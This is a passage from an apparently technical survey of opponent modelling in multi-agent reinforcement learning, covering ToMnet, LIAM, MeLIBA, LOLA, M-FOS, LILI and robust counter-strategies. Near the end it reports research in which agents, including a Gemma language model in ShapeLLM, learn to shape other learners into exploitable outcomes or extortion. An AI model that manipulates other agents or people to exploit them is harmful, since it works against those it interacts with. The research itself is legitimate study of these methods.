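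ToMnet could make these predictions without representing beliefs as such, by learning that an agent's next step depends mainly on what is near it. Rabinowitz and colleagues warn against crediting the architecture with a special ability, and argue that such predictions can arise simply from watching competent agents that see only part of their world.

To make ToMnet predict beliefs explicitly, the researchers had to train the observed agents to report where they thought each object was, then train ToMnet to predict those reports. The agents' reports and actions came from the same internal state, but the reports did not influence the actions. The researchers doubt that this approach would scale, because an observer rarely has access to others' beliefs and couldn't predict their beliefs about everything.

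ToMnet also needs a lot of data. According to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the cognitive scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger criticised ToMnet for using 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant, who would have had to see 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day to learn the same way. Later researchers have built ToMnet's design into agents that act. *ToMCAT* (2025) gives both kinds of embedding to cooperative agents, which plan with a diffusion model, a network that generates its output by gradually removing noise.

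### Imitating agents and telling them apart

In *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems*, Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2018) trained an encoder both to predict an agent's actions and to distinguish that agent from others. The encoder turns each observation-action pair into a vector and averages the vectors over an episode.

In the imitation task, the encoder embeds one episode of an agent's play, and a decoder uses the embedding to predict the same agent's actions in another episode. Because the episodes differ, the embedding can't simply store a list of moves.

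The identification task compares three episodes: a reference episode, another by the same agent and one by a different agent. Let d₊ be the distance between the embeddings of the two episodes by the same agent, and d₋ the distance from the reference to the different agent. The loss is

1 / (1 + exp(d₋ − d₊))².

If both distances are equal, the loss is 0.25. If another episode by the same agent is at distance 1 and an episode by a different agent is at distance 3, the loss falls to about 0.01. Training therefore pulls episodes by the same agent together and pushes episodes by different agents apart.

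The researchers tested this on 25 agents that control simulated four-legged robots in wrestling matches. They divided the average distance between embeddings of the same agent by the average distance between embeddings of different agents, so a lower ratio means the embeddings separate the agents better. For agents absent from the encoder's training, the ratio was 0.23 with imitation alone, 0.27 with identification alone and 0.21 with both. Imitation alone therefore separated the agents better than identification alone, even though identification trains the encoder to tell agents apart. In a communication game, identification did better, with a ratio of 0.82 compared with 0.86 for imitation.

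They also gave the embeddings to new wrestlers as an extra input. The new wrestlers won nearly all their matches against their training opponents with or without embeddings, but those with embeddings did better against unseen opponents. In the communication game, a speaker had to guide a listener to a landmark, and scores closer to zero were better. With familiar listeners, speakers scored about the same without embeddings (−11.66) as with the combined embeddings (−11.77). With unseen listeners, the combined embeddings improved the score from −18.99 to −17.20.

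### Modelling from the agent's own observations

The encoder in Grover and colleagues' method takes the opponent's observations and actions as input. An agent usually lacks this information during play. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) proposed Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM), whose encoder needs only the modelling agent's own observations and actions.

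Let x_t be the modelling agent's observation at step t and a_t its action. Let y_t be the opponent's observation and o_t the opponent's action. A recurrent encoder f computes the embedding

z_t = f(x₁, …, x_t, a₁, …, a_{t−1}).

From z_t, the decoder produces a guess ŷ(z_t) at what the opponent sees and a probability p(o | z_t) for each action it might take. Over an episode of H steps, the loss is

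L = (1/H) Σₜ [ ‖ŷ(z_t) − y_t‖² − log p(o_t | z_t) ].

The first term is the squared error of the predicted observation, and the second is the cross-entropy loss for the action. If the opponent sees food at position (2, 3), and the decoder predicts (2, 2) and assigns a probability of 0.5 to the opponent's actual action, that step adds 1 + 0.69 = 1.69 to the loss.

The designer must be able to record the true y_t and o_t during training, but only to compute the reconstruction loss. The policy trains alongside the encoder and decoder by ordinary reinforcement learning, but its loss doesn't update the encoder. The embedding therefore contains what helps to reconstruct the opponent's side of the game, whether or not it is useful to the policy. After training, the designer discards the decoder and keeps the encoder.

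Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM in three games, each with ten fixed opponent policies. In all three, LIAM's returns were closer to those of an agent that could see the opponent's observations and actions during play than to those of an agent with memory but no opponent model.

An encoder trained to identify which of the ten policies the agent faced, as in type-based methods, did nearly as well as LIAM in a communication game, where the policies used clearly different messages. It did worse in a foraging game and a chase, where it couldn't tell the policies apart. Identity labels are of little use when different opponents look the same to the agent, but an opponent's current action and surroundings can still be partly predictable.

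In the communication game, some of LIAM's benefit comes from learning about the world from the opponent's observations, rather than learning the opponent's habits or motives. Each of two agents has to reach the landmark of its own colour but can see only the other's colour, so each must learn its colour from the other's messages. The opponent's observation includes the modelling agent's colour, so LIAM learns that colour by learning to reconstruct the observation. After ten steps, it recovered the colour more than 90 per cent of the time. Removing either part of the loss lowered the returns significantly.

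LIAM can learn only about opponents whose actions affect what the modelling agent observes. If an opponent does not affect these observations, the embedding remains an average over all the opponents in training. Papoudakis and colleagues did not study opponents that try to deceive the model, leaving this to future work.

Several later systems keep this design but change its parts. *TransAM* (2025) replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, the architecture behind language models, to embed the other agents' policies from the agent's own trajectory. *FOE-Dreamer* uses the same encoder-decoder pattern to model cyber attackers. Its defender trains partly on imagined play and recomputes the embedding as the imagined attack unfolds.

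Other systems do not use a separate embedding of the teammate, so any information about the teammate is held in the network's internal activity. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) studies networks that take the record of play with a teammate as context and directly output the agent's next action. One method trains on the records of agents that improve from random to expert play, so the network can learn how to explore a new teammate's behaviour. Another trains the network to output the best action for a given record, which teaches it to use information about the teammate but not to seek it out.

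### Lasting traits and changing states

Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, applied ToMnet's distinction between character and mental state to an agent that plays. Their method, MeLIBA, describes each opponent with two latent variables, one permanent and one changing, which the network infers because it can't observe them directly.

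They illustrate the difference with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 1. If only one swerves, it gets 0 and the other gets 8. If neither swerves, each gets −1. The opponent is one of three types, which swerve after the agent has swerved once, twice or three times in a row. Against the second type, the agent should swerve twice, go straight as the opponent swerves, and repeat, which earns 8 points every three rounds. The agent therefore has to know the opponent's type, which never changes, and how many times the agent itself has swerved since it last went straight, which changes every round.

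MeLIBA's encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each variable. The decoder predicts the opponent's actions for the rest of the game, and a penalty discourages larger changes in the estimates than the new evidence requires. The policy receives both the means and the standard deviations, so it can learn to probe an opponent while the uncertainty is large. The type-based planner behaved similarly in the prisoner's dilemma, but MeLIBA does this without searching through possible futures during play.

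In the game of chicken, the permanent variable distinguished the three opponent types after one or two rounds, and the changing variable tracked the number of swerves. A version with only the permanent variable couldn't solve the game, but its decoder also had no memory, so the missing variable may not fully explain the failure. A recurrent network with no opponent model learned the best strategy quickly, since such a small game hardly requires a separate one.

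The results were different in a treasure hunt in which two partners carry coloured coins to matching banks. Two kinds of partner each collected one colour, and a third alternated between colours. MeLIBA scored 10.1, the recurrent network without a model 7.7, and a policy that couldn't adapt 1.3. The version with only a permanent variable scored 10.0, even though the third kind of partner kept switching colours. Parts of an embedding don't necessarily contain what their names suggest. Zintgraf and colleagues explain that the encoder could update this "permanent" variable to record the last coin the partner had collected, which was enough to predict its next one.

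MeLIBA requires access to the full state and the opponents' actions during play. It handles opponents that adapt within a game but assumes they start afresh in the next one.

### What a probe can show

To find out what an embedding contains, researchers often train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier that predicts some property from the frozen encoder's output. If the probe can identify the opponent, the embedding contains information that distinguishes the opponents.

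The information about opponents in an embedding may not come from training the encoder. Even a recurrent network with random weights mixes its inputs into a summary that a classifier can sometimes use. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues controlled for this when they tested their own embeddings, including one trained to predict the modelling agent's future reward. They trained a classifier to identify opponents on 1,600 episodes and tested it on 400 others. In all three games, it was more accurate with the trained embeddings than with those from a random encoder of the same design. With the random encoder, accuracy was near chance in a simple form of poker but higher than chance in a chase game and a foraging game, so some of the information in those two games was available without training the encoder.

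The right control for a probe depends on what the probe is looking for. *IRumAI* (2026) trained an agent to play rummy without an opponent model, then probed its policy network for the cards in the opponent's hand. A player can guess some of these by ruling out the cards it can see, so the paper compared the probe with a card counter that treats all the remaining cards as equally likely. The 13 cards that the probe rated most likely included more of the opponent's hand than the card counter's top 13, by 9.9 percentage points. The network had apparently learned to infer something about the hand from which cards the opponent picked up and discarded.

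A successful probe also doesn't show that the policy uses the information. In the treasure hunt, Zintgraf and colleagues could partly recover the partner's type from the recurrent network that had no opponent model, and they suggest that the network may not have learned to act on the type. It must have adapted to some extent, because it far outscored the policy that couldn't adapt, but it scored well below MeLIBA.

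Identifying an opponent from its embedding does not show which of the opponent's properties the embedding records. If one opponent wants the northern food and turns left at walls, while another wants the eastern food and turns right, a probe could tell them apart by either difference. One way to separate the two is to probe for the goal itself, using opponents and layouts that were absent from training.

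Embeddings that identify opponents well may be worse for other purposes. In *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared Grover and colleagues' encoder with one trained only to match episodes by the same player. They tested both in Leduc poker, a game small enough to analyse exactly. A linear classifier picked the right player from 500 in 57.8 per cent of cases with the matching encoder and 38.9 per cent with Grover's. They then used the embeddings of two players to predict how much one would win from the other. Compared with always guessing the average, Grover's encoder reduced the error by 18.7 per cent and the matching encoder by 8.6 per cent. The encoders also had different architectures, so their training objectives may not explain the whole difference.

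A more direct way to test whether a policy uses an embedding is to change the embedding and observe the effect. Grover and colleagues gave their trained wrestlers either the embedding of a randomly chosen different opponent or a vector of zeros, and the wrestlers did worse in both cases. Performance fell most with the zeros, but no such vector had appeared in training, so the wrong opponent's embedding is the fairer test. The drop in performance is evidence that the policy relied on the embedding, but it doesn't show which property of the opponent mattered. Rabinowitz and colleagues came closer to identifying what an embedding represents, using the agents that had no memory. They set the character embedding to the centre of each of the two groups and compared ToMnet's predictions square by square. This revealed the two ways of following walls.

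## Opponents that learn and reason about the modeller

Some opponents change their behaviour in response to the modelling agent. Suppose a striker in air hockey shoots left or right, always choosing the side the blocker didn't defend last time. A blocker that uses fictitious play defends the side that has received the most shots so far. If it keeps to its previous side when the counts are tied, it ends up stopping one shot in four, although guessing at random would stop half. A blocker that counts shots separately according to which side it defended last time learns the striker's rule and then stops every shot.

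A type-based blocker also stops every shot once it identifies the rule, provided the rule is among its types. Goal inference helps less. The blocker correctly infers that the striker wants to score, but to predict the side, it also has to know where the striker expects the blocker to be. An embedding of recent play describes a strategy that the striker may be about to drop.

The problem gets harder if the striker notices that the blocker has learned its rule. The striker's next shot then depends on its model of the blocker, which may include the blocker's model of the striker.

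### Level-k reasoning

Level-k reasoning handles this circularity by giving each player a fixed depth of reasoning. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without considering the other player. A level-1 player plays a best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose level 0 plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Level 1 then plays paper, level 2 scissors, level 3 rock and level 4 paper again. Scissors wins every round against level 1 but averages −0.25 against level 0, so thinking one level too far is worse than playing at random. If the agent thinks its opponent is level 1 with probability p and otherwise level 0, it expects 0.25(1 − p) from paper and p − 0.25(1 − p) from scissors, so it should play scissors if p is above one third.

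The agent can treat the levels as types and update their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Seeing the opponent play rock once rules out level 1. But levels 1 and 4 always make the same move here, so the agent can't tell them apart by their play. A learning opponent may also move up a level once it starts losing. The predictions depend on the rule for level 0, which the designer has to supply.

### Beliefs about beliefs

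*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011, first published in 2005) combined recursive reasoning with planning over time. It started from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent acts on a belief, a probability for each possible state. In the paper's interactive POMDP, the belief assigns a probability to each pair (s, m), where s is a state of the environment and m is a model of the opponent.

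A subintentional model only maps the opponent's history to probabilities for its actions. Examples are fictitious play, a finite automaton, and a model in which every action is equally likely. An intentional model describes the opponent as a rational agent with beliefs, a reward function, and limits on what it can do and observe. The opponent's beliefs may also cover the modelling agent, including what that agent believes about the opponent.

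One example is a game with a tiger behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. An agent gains 10 points for finding the prize and loses 100 for finding the tiger. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point and gives the tiger's side correctly 85 per cent of the time. Two agents play at once, and whenever either opens a door, the game places the tiger at random again.

An agent that has heard one growl from the left puts the probability that the tiger is behind the left door at 0.85. Opening the right door would earn it an average of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so it should keep listening. After a second growl from the left, the probability is 0.97 and opening the right door earns an average of 6.7. But if the other agent opened a door between the two growls, the first growl is no longer evidence of where the tiger is, and the probability is still 0.85.

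The agent therefore has to predict whether the other agent has opened a door, which depends on what the other agent has heard. An agent with an intentional model can work out that a rational agent with the same payoffs won't open a door after only one growl. An agent using an ordinary POMDP can only treat the other agent as noise. If it assumes a fixed 20 per cent chance that the other agent opens a door each turn, its belief after the two growls is 0.95, whatever the other agent has heard.

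After each step, the agent uses each model to predict what the opponent did. For an intentional model, it also considers what the opponent might have observed and uses this to update the beliefs inside the model. It then reweights each pair of state and model by how well the pair explains the agent's own observation. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that agents cannot see or directly change each other's models, so an agent can influence another's beliefs only by doing something the other can observe.

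These beliefs could nest forever, which would make exact calculation impossible, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop at a finite level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the environment and treats the others as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of the others, and so on. If an agent considers M models at each of l levels, it has to solve roughly M^l POMDPs. With ten models and three levels, that is about 1,000 POMDPs, and even one is very hard to solve exactly. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) reduces the computation by sampling.

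Stopping the recursion also limits how well the agent can predict. It may fail against an opponent that reasons more deeply. Adding another level doesn't remove the problem, because the opponent could add one too.

### When rational players can't predict each other

Even players with unlimited computing power may fail to predict each other. In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) showed that four reasonable premises conflict in many infinitely repeated games:

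1. Each player starts with beliefs about the other's strategy, updates them by Bayes' rule and plays a best response.
2. Each player has a set of "conventional" strategies, and the players' beliefs are open-minded about these sets. Whichever conventional strategies the two players use, each player learns to predict how the game will continue.
3. The sets are "neutral", which means roughly that they don't depend on the payoffs, they treat both players alike, and they include trivial variants of their members, such as the same strategy with two actions swapped. All strategies that remember only the last ten rounds form such a set.
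4. Each player has a best response within its own set.

Matching pennies illustrates Nachbar's argument. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. For any deterministic strategy in the first player's set, neutrality implies that the second player's set contains a strategy that always shows the opposite side. If the two strategies met, the first player would learn to foresee losing every round, by the second premise. It could then do better by choosing at random, which averages 0, so the original strategy can't have been a best response to open-minded beliefs. Randomised strategies can't satisfy the fourth premise either, because a randomised strategy is a best response only if every deterministic strategy it mixes is one too.

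Nachbar gives an example with three conventional strategies: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin toss each round. A player that considers all three possible can do best by watching the first round and then committing to one side. Suppose both players show heads in the first round and then follow this plan. The player who wants a match stays with heads and loses every round from then on, because the other switches to tails. The loser has seen its opponent play both heads and tails, so it concludes that the opponent is tossing a coin and sees no reason to change.

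The theorem shows only that open-mindedness can't guarantee accurate prediction. Kalai and Lehrer's convergence theorem avoids the conflict by assuming that the players' beliefs allow for what will actually happen. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extended the impossibility result to more general conditions. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, objects that the second premise is too strong, since players only need to learn to predict optimal play. With this weaker requirement, Bayesian players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games.

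Foster and Young (2012, first published in 2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, place no restrictions on beliefs or learning rules. Their theorem has these premises:

1. Both players are perfectly rational. Given its forecast of the other's play, each maximises its expected discounted payoff.
2. The game is close to a zero-sum game such as matching pennies, in which every equilibrium requires the players to randomise over all their actions.
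3. Before play begins, chance adds a small amount to each payoff, drawn from a continuous range. Each player knows the distribution and its own payoffs, but not the other's.
4. The players learn about each other only from the actions they observe.

With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium.

The reasoning is simplest for players who care only about the current round. If one player is certain to show heads and the other predicts this, the other has a single best reply, and the first player would then want to switch to tails. Both can predict correctly only if they randomise. But a perfectly rational player randomises only when two actions have exactly the same expected payoff.

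Suppose the player who wants the coins to differ gets 1.02 for winning with heads, 1 for winning with tails and −1 for losing. It is indifferent between heads and tails only if it thinks the other player will show heads with probability 2.02/4.02, or about 0.5025. A finite record of play supports only finitely many forecasts, so the probability that the random payoffs make a player exactly indifferent under one of them is zero. The players therefore don't randomise, and at least one of them forecasts badly. Foster and Young need a much longer proof for players who plan ahead.

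The failure concerns forecasts of the next move, and the long-run averages may still look regular to an outsider. According to the abstract of the version published in 2001, predicted and actual probabilities differ substantially "a positive fraction of the time", so forecasts could still be good at other times.

Practical systems drop some of these assumptions. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) drops perfect rationality by modelling players who use a softmax rule, like the exponential rule in inverse planning, and assume that their partners do the same. These players randomise even when one action is slightly better, so the argument from exact indifference no longer applies. Type-based agents can drop neutrality, because a designer chooses which opponents they consider. Other methods assume that the opponent follows a simpler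 learning rule than the modelling agent, or give the agent access to the opponent's rewards.

### Learning with opponent-learning awareness

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, model how the opponent learns. Their method, LOLA, assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, meaning one that improves its own return in small steps and treats everyone else as fixed. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. A naive first agent would adjust θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead adjusts θ₁ to increase

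V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Δθ₂ is the opponent's expected next update, ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂, and η is the size of the opponent's steps. The expected update depends on θ₁, so the agent can influence what its opponent learns by changing its own policy. Differentiating through the update, with some simplification, gives the learning rule

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ [ ∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂ ],

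where δ is the agent's own step size. The first term is ordinary learning. The second combines how much the opponent's parameters matter to the agent, ∇₂V₁, with how the agent's parameters change the opponent's learning, ∇₁∇₂V₂.

For example, suppose an opponent does the agent a favour with probability y, and the agent returns each favour with probability x. Each favour lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3, so the expected payoffs are V₁ = y(3 − x) for the agent and V₂ = y(3x − 1) for the opponent. At x = y = 0.5, the first term, ∂V₁/∂x, is −0.5, so a naive learner returns fewer favours. Once x falls below one third, the opponent loses by doing favours and learns to stop. With η = 0.1, LOLA's second term is 0.1 × 2.5 × 3 = 0.75. The total is 0.25, so the LOLA agent returns more favours, and the opponent learns to do more of them.

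To calculate the second term, the agent needs the opponent's value function V₂, and therefore the opponent's rewards. In this example, an agent that knew only how often the opponent does favours couldn't tell whether returning them would encourage more.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Two naive learners ended up defecting and averaged −1.98 per round. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly learned tit-for-tat. In matching pennies, LOLA agents nearly always converged to the equilibrium, while the naive learners didn't converge.

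In these versions, the agent could read the opponent's exact policy parameters. In another version, it estimates them from the opponent's observed actions by maximum likelihood, and keeps refitting the estimates to recent data because the opponent is learning. The agent's update still uses the opponent's rewards.

Foerster and colleagues tried both versions in the Coin Game, where an agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but taking one of the other agent's colour makes that agent lose 2 points. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they knew each other's parameters, compared with about 60 per cent when they estimated them. The agents couldn't recover the true parameters because different parameters can produce the same behaviour, and the errors in their estimates made their updates noisier.

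LOLA assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the result as "arrogant" behaviour, in which each agent tries to shape the other without adapting to being shaped. Lu, Willi and colleagues found an example in the game of chicken, with a penalty of 100 for each driver in a crash. LOLA learned to drive straight so that its opponent would learn to swerve. This worked against naive learners, but two LOLA agents averaged −85.96.

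Later methods tried to fix this. COLA looks for updates that remain consistent when both agents use them. Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) restores a term that LOLA's simplification leaves out. *LOQA* (2024) explains that SOS moves between LOLA and a more cautious method with strong convergence guarantees. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes LOLA's failures to agents that push ahead because they assume the opponent will give way.

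### Shaping without the opponent's rewards

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed the need to know the opponent's rewards and learning rule. Its method, M-FOS, treats the opponent's whole learning process as a larger game, in which each step is a complete episode of the original game. At each step, the agent chooses its policy for the next episode, and its reward is its own return from that episode. The opponent then updates its policy as it normally would. Over many runs of this larger game, the agent learns by trial and error which policies lead the opponent to learn behaviour that raises the agent's return.

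The table shows average rewards per round in the prisoner's dilemma, where each opponent made 100 updates.

| Agent and opponent | Agent's reward | Opponent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Against the naive learner, M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between exploiting it and defecting. Against an opponent that always found the best response to M-FOS's next policy, M-FOS learned something close to extortion, which rewards the opponent for cooperating but keeps a larger share of the gains.

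The result against LOLA is less secure than it looks in the table, because Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisation methods and reported the better result for each matchup. M-FOS exploited LOLA when trained with a genetic algorithm, but with the other method M-FOS scored −1.03 and LOLA −1.02.

M-FOS agents cooperated with each other after training that began with naive opponents and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents. This schedule draws on cognitive hierarchies, which are models of players who reason to different depths. In these small games, M-FOS had access to the opponent's current policy. In a version of the Coin Game, it had only the record of past episodes but still exploited a standard reinforcement learner, scoring 44.26 to the learner's −24.62.

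Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) doesn't require knowledge of the opponent's goals, but it does require a great deal of experience of the opponent learning. Training repeatedly resets the opponent and lets it learn again, which is easy in simulation but not with a real opponent.

### Predicting how a partner will change between encounters

Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, use an embedding to predict what the other agent will do in the next encounter. Their method, LILI, assumes that the other agent keeps one strategy throughout an encounter and may change it afterwards, depending on what happened. LILI's encoder E reads the modelling agent's record of the last encounter, τᵢ₋₁, and produces the embedding

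zᵢ = E(τᵢ₋₁),

which represents the other agent's strategy in encounter i. A decoder uses zᵢ to predict the states and rewards that the modelling agent will experience in that encounter. If the striker aims at the side the blocker just left open, the same record that shows where the blocker stood also shows where the next shot will go. The method needs neither the other agent's rewards nor labels for its strategies.

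The agent learns to maximise reward over a whole series of encounters, so it can give up some reward now to move the other agent to a more convenient strategy. In one simulation, the agent chased a target that it couldn't see. The target moved one way around a circle if the agent had finished the last encounter inside the circle, and the other way if outside. With a version of LILI that maximised reward only within the current encounter, the agent followed the target wherever it went. With the full method, the agent deliberately stopped short of the target or overshot it, which kept the target close to the agent's starting point.

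Xie and colleagues also trained a robot to block air hockey shots from another robot, which aimed away from where the last shot was blocked. A standard learner with no embedding specialised in one half of the table and blocked 44 per cent of the last 100 shots, while LILI blocked 91 per cent. LILI also received a bonus for blocks on the left, and learned to make the striker shoot left 41 per cent of the time. With a version of LILI that considered only the current encounter, the striker's shots stayed evenly spread over the left, middle and right.

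Against one human expert who used the same kind of strategy, the version that didn't try to influence its opponent blocked 29 of 40 shots, and the standard learner blocked 18. The full method was too brittle for people because it had learned to block with the edge of its paddle, so it often missed when a person's shot was slightly off. Xie and colleagues also note that other reinforcement learners may not have the predictable strategies that LILI requires.

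### Recent work on learning-aware agents

Newer methods still aim to shape opponents but avoid LOLA's second derivatives, which are hard to estimate. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) derives an unbiased learning rule that doesn't use them. Its agents take as input long histories that contain evidence of how the other agents have been learning.

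Another approach, Advantage Alignment, changes the signal that tells an agent which actions to reinforce. As *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) explains, this signal is normally the action's advantage A, meaning how much better it is than the agent's average action in that state. With two agents, Advantage Alignment replaces it with

A*₁(t) = A₁(t) + βγ [ Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A₁(k) ] A₂(t),

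where A₁(t) and A₂(t) are the two agents' advantages at step t, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of shaping. If earlier play has gone well for the first agent, the sum is positive and the agent learns to favour actions that also benefit the second. If it has gone badly, the agent learns to favour actions that hurt the second. The formula works with several agents and partial observability, but it still needs an estimate of the other agent's advantages, which depend on its rewards.

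*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) extended model-free shaping to language models. Its method, ShapeLLM, trains a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to play repeated games against another copy of the model. The opponent updates after every 20-round episode, while the shaping model updates only after five episodes. The shaping model's prompt contains the last round and a running count of outcomes, such as how often both players have cooperated. From these counts, it can observe the effects of the opponent's learning without seeing the opponent's parameters or rewards. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. The shaping model steered its opponents into outcomes it could exploit in that game, in matching pennies and in chicken. In cooperative games, shaping improved the joint result.

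The most recent work suggests that agents may not need a separate method for shaping. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues trained sequence models that take the whole game so far as input and adapt to the other player without changing their weights. Each model played half of its games of prisoner's dilemma against another learner and half against a simple player with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. The model's input did not identify which kind of player it faced.

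The models learned to cooperate with each other, but they defected when Weis and colleagues trained them only against each other or told them in advance who they were facing. With that information, the models did not need to infer their opponent from play, and that inference was apparently what had led them to cooperate.

Weis and colleagues first trained a model only against simple players. It learned to identify each one and move towards a best response within a single game of 100 rounds. They then froze this model and trained a new one against it. The new model learned extortion, because the frozen model would adapt to unfair terms. Finally, they trained two extortionate models against each other, and each pushed the other towards cooperation. The experiments used small networks in a game with only two actions, so they don't show whether the same thing happens with larger networks or more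 complex games.

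## Turning a model into a decision

An agent can play a best response to its opponent model's predictions, as Weis and colleagues' frozen model learned to do, but it can also use the predictions in other ways or limit how far it relies on them. Its options depend on what the opponent model predicts.

### Four routes from a model to an action

If the model gives a probability for each action the opponent might take next, the agent can choose the action with the highest expected value:

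a\* = argmaxₐ Σₒ p(o | h) Q(s, a, o).

Here p(o | h) is the predicted probability of the opponent's action o, and Q(s, a, o) is the return the agent expects after both actions. Action counts and neural predictors give p(o | h) directly. An agent with a posterior over types can compute it by averaging the types' predictions, weighted by the posterior. An agent that has inferred a goal can use a planner to work out how an opponent with that goal would act. But the formula uses the model for only one move. If the agent learned Q against a mixture of opponents, its estimate of later rewards still reflects that mixture.

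Tree search applies the model to later moves as well. Before acting, the agent simulates many continuations of the game, drawing each of the opponent's moves from the model. Classic chess programs instead assume the opponent always makes its best reply. Suppose one move sets a trap that gains 10 points if the opponent falls into it and loses 2 if not, while a quiet move gains 1. A program that assumes best replies plays the quiet move. If the model gives the opponent a 30 per cent chance of falling into the trap, the trap is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6 points on average, so the agent plays it.

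The search needs predictions for positions that may never have come up, so types, goals and neural networks suit it better than tables of counts. Huang and colleagues, for example, guide a search with inferred goals. How accurate the predictions must be depends on the kind of search. *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* (2020) tested this in a strategy game. Monte Carlo tree search, which gives more simulations to the moves that have done well so far, almost always played better with an opponent model, however inaccurate. A second planner, which evolves whole sequences of its own moves, usually played better only with an accurate model. With a poor one, it did worse than when it assumed the opponent would do nothing.

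A learned model also slows the search down. *Know your Enemy* (2023) used a neural network to predict opponents' moves in Pommerman, a game in which players lay bombs in a maze. Choosing each move took far longer than with a scripted model, partly because the prototype ran the network on one position at a time. *BRExIt* (2022) trains one network both to imitate the moves a search finds and to predict the opponents' moves. The search uses these predictions during training, and afterwards the network can in principle act without searching.

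An agent with little time to think during a game can prepare its responses beforehand. Albrecht and Stone describe how a model that predicts only the opponent's class, such as "defensive", lets the agent choose a precomputed strategy that works well against that class. This approach suits models that identify agent types, and it works without predicting individual actions. However, the agent must have already prepared a suitable response, and it can choose entirely the wrong one if it misclassifies the opponent.

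The agent can also feed a goal or an embedding directly into its policy network without first turning it into predicted actions. SOM does this with goals and LIAM with embeddings. The policy then has the form π(a | x, z), where x is the observation and z is the goal or embedding. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues compute four embeddings and train a gate along with the policy. The gate controls how much of each embedding reaches the policy, much as DRON's gate weights its experts. Acting takes one pass through the networks, but the designer has no setting that controls how much the policy relies on z, and an unseen opponent may produce a z unlike any in training.

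### What a wrong model costs

The opponent in the earlier example has played rock 50 per cent of the time, paper 30 per cent and scissors 20 per cent. Always playing paper earns 0.3 a round on average while those frequencies hold, but loses 1 a round if the opponent switches to scissors. Choosing uniformly among the three actions earns 0 on average in both cases.

A simple compromise is to play paper with probability p and choose uniformly otherwise. This earns 0.3p a round against the modelled opponent and loses p a round against an opponent that always plays scissors. That loss is the policy's exploitability, the amount it can lose, relative to safe play, against a worst-case reply. If the modelled frequencies hold with probability c and the opponent otherwise plays scissors, the agent expects 0.3pc − p(1 − c), which is positive only if c is above 77 per cent. Below that, lowering p reduces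 the expected loss but can't turn it into a gain.

The agent can earn more for the same risk. With p = 1/3, the simple mixture earns 0.1 on average against the modelled frequencies and can lose up to 0.33 on average if the opponent changes strategy. If the agent instead plays paper two thirds of the time, rock one third and never scissors, it earns 2/3 × 0.3 − 1/3 × 0.1, or about 0.17, with the same maximum loss. The simple mixture plays scissors 22 per cent of the time, although scissors does worst against this opponent. The better policy drops scissors and plays rock more often, which protects the agent if the opponent turns to scissors.

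### Restricted Nash responses

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) gives a general method for finding such policies. In its example, a player has a model of an old poker program and must face a new version. The player might expect the new version to play 75 per cent of hands as before and the rest in some unknown way. The method computes a restricted Nash response, which is the player's equilibrium policy in a modified game where the opponent must follow the model with probability q and can otherwise play whatever hurts the player most.

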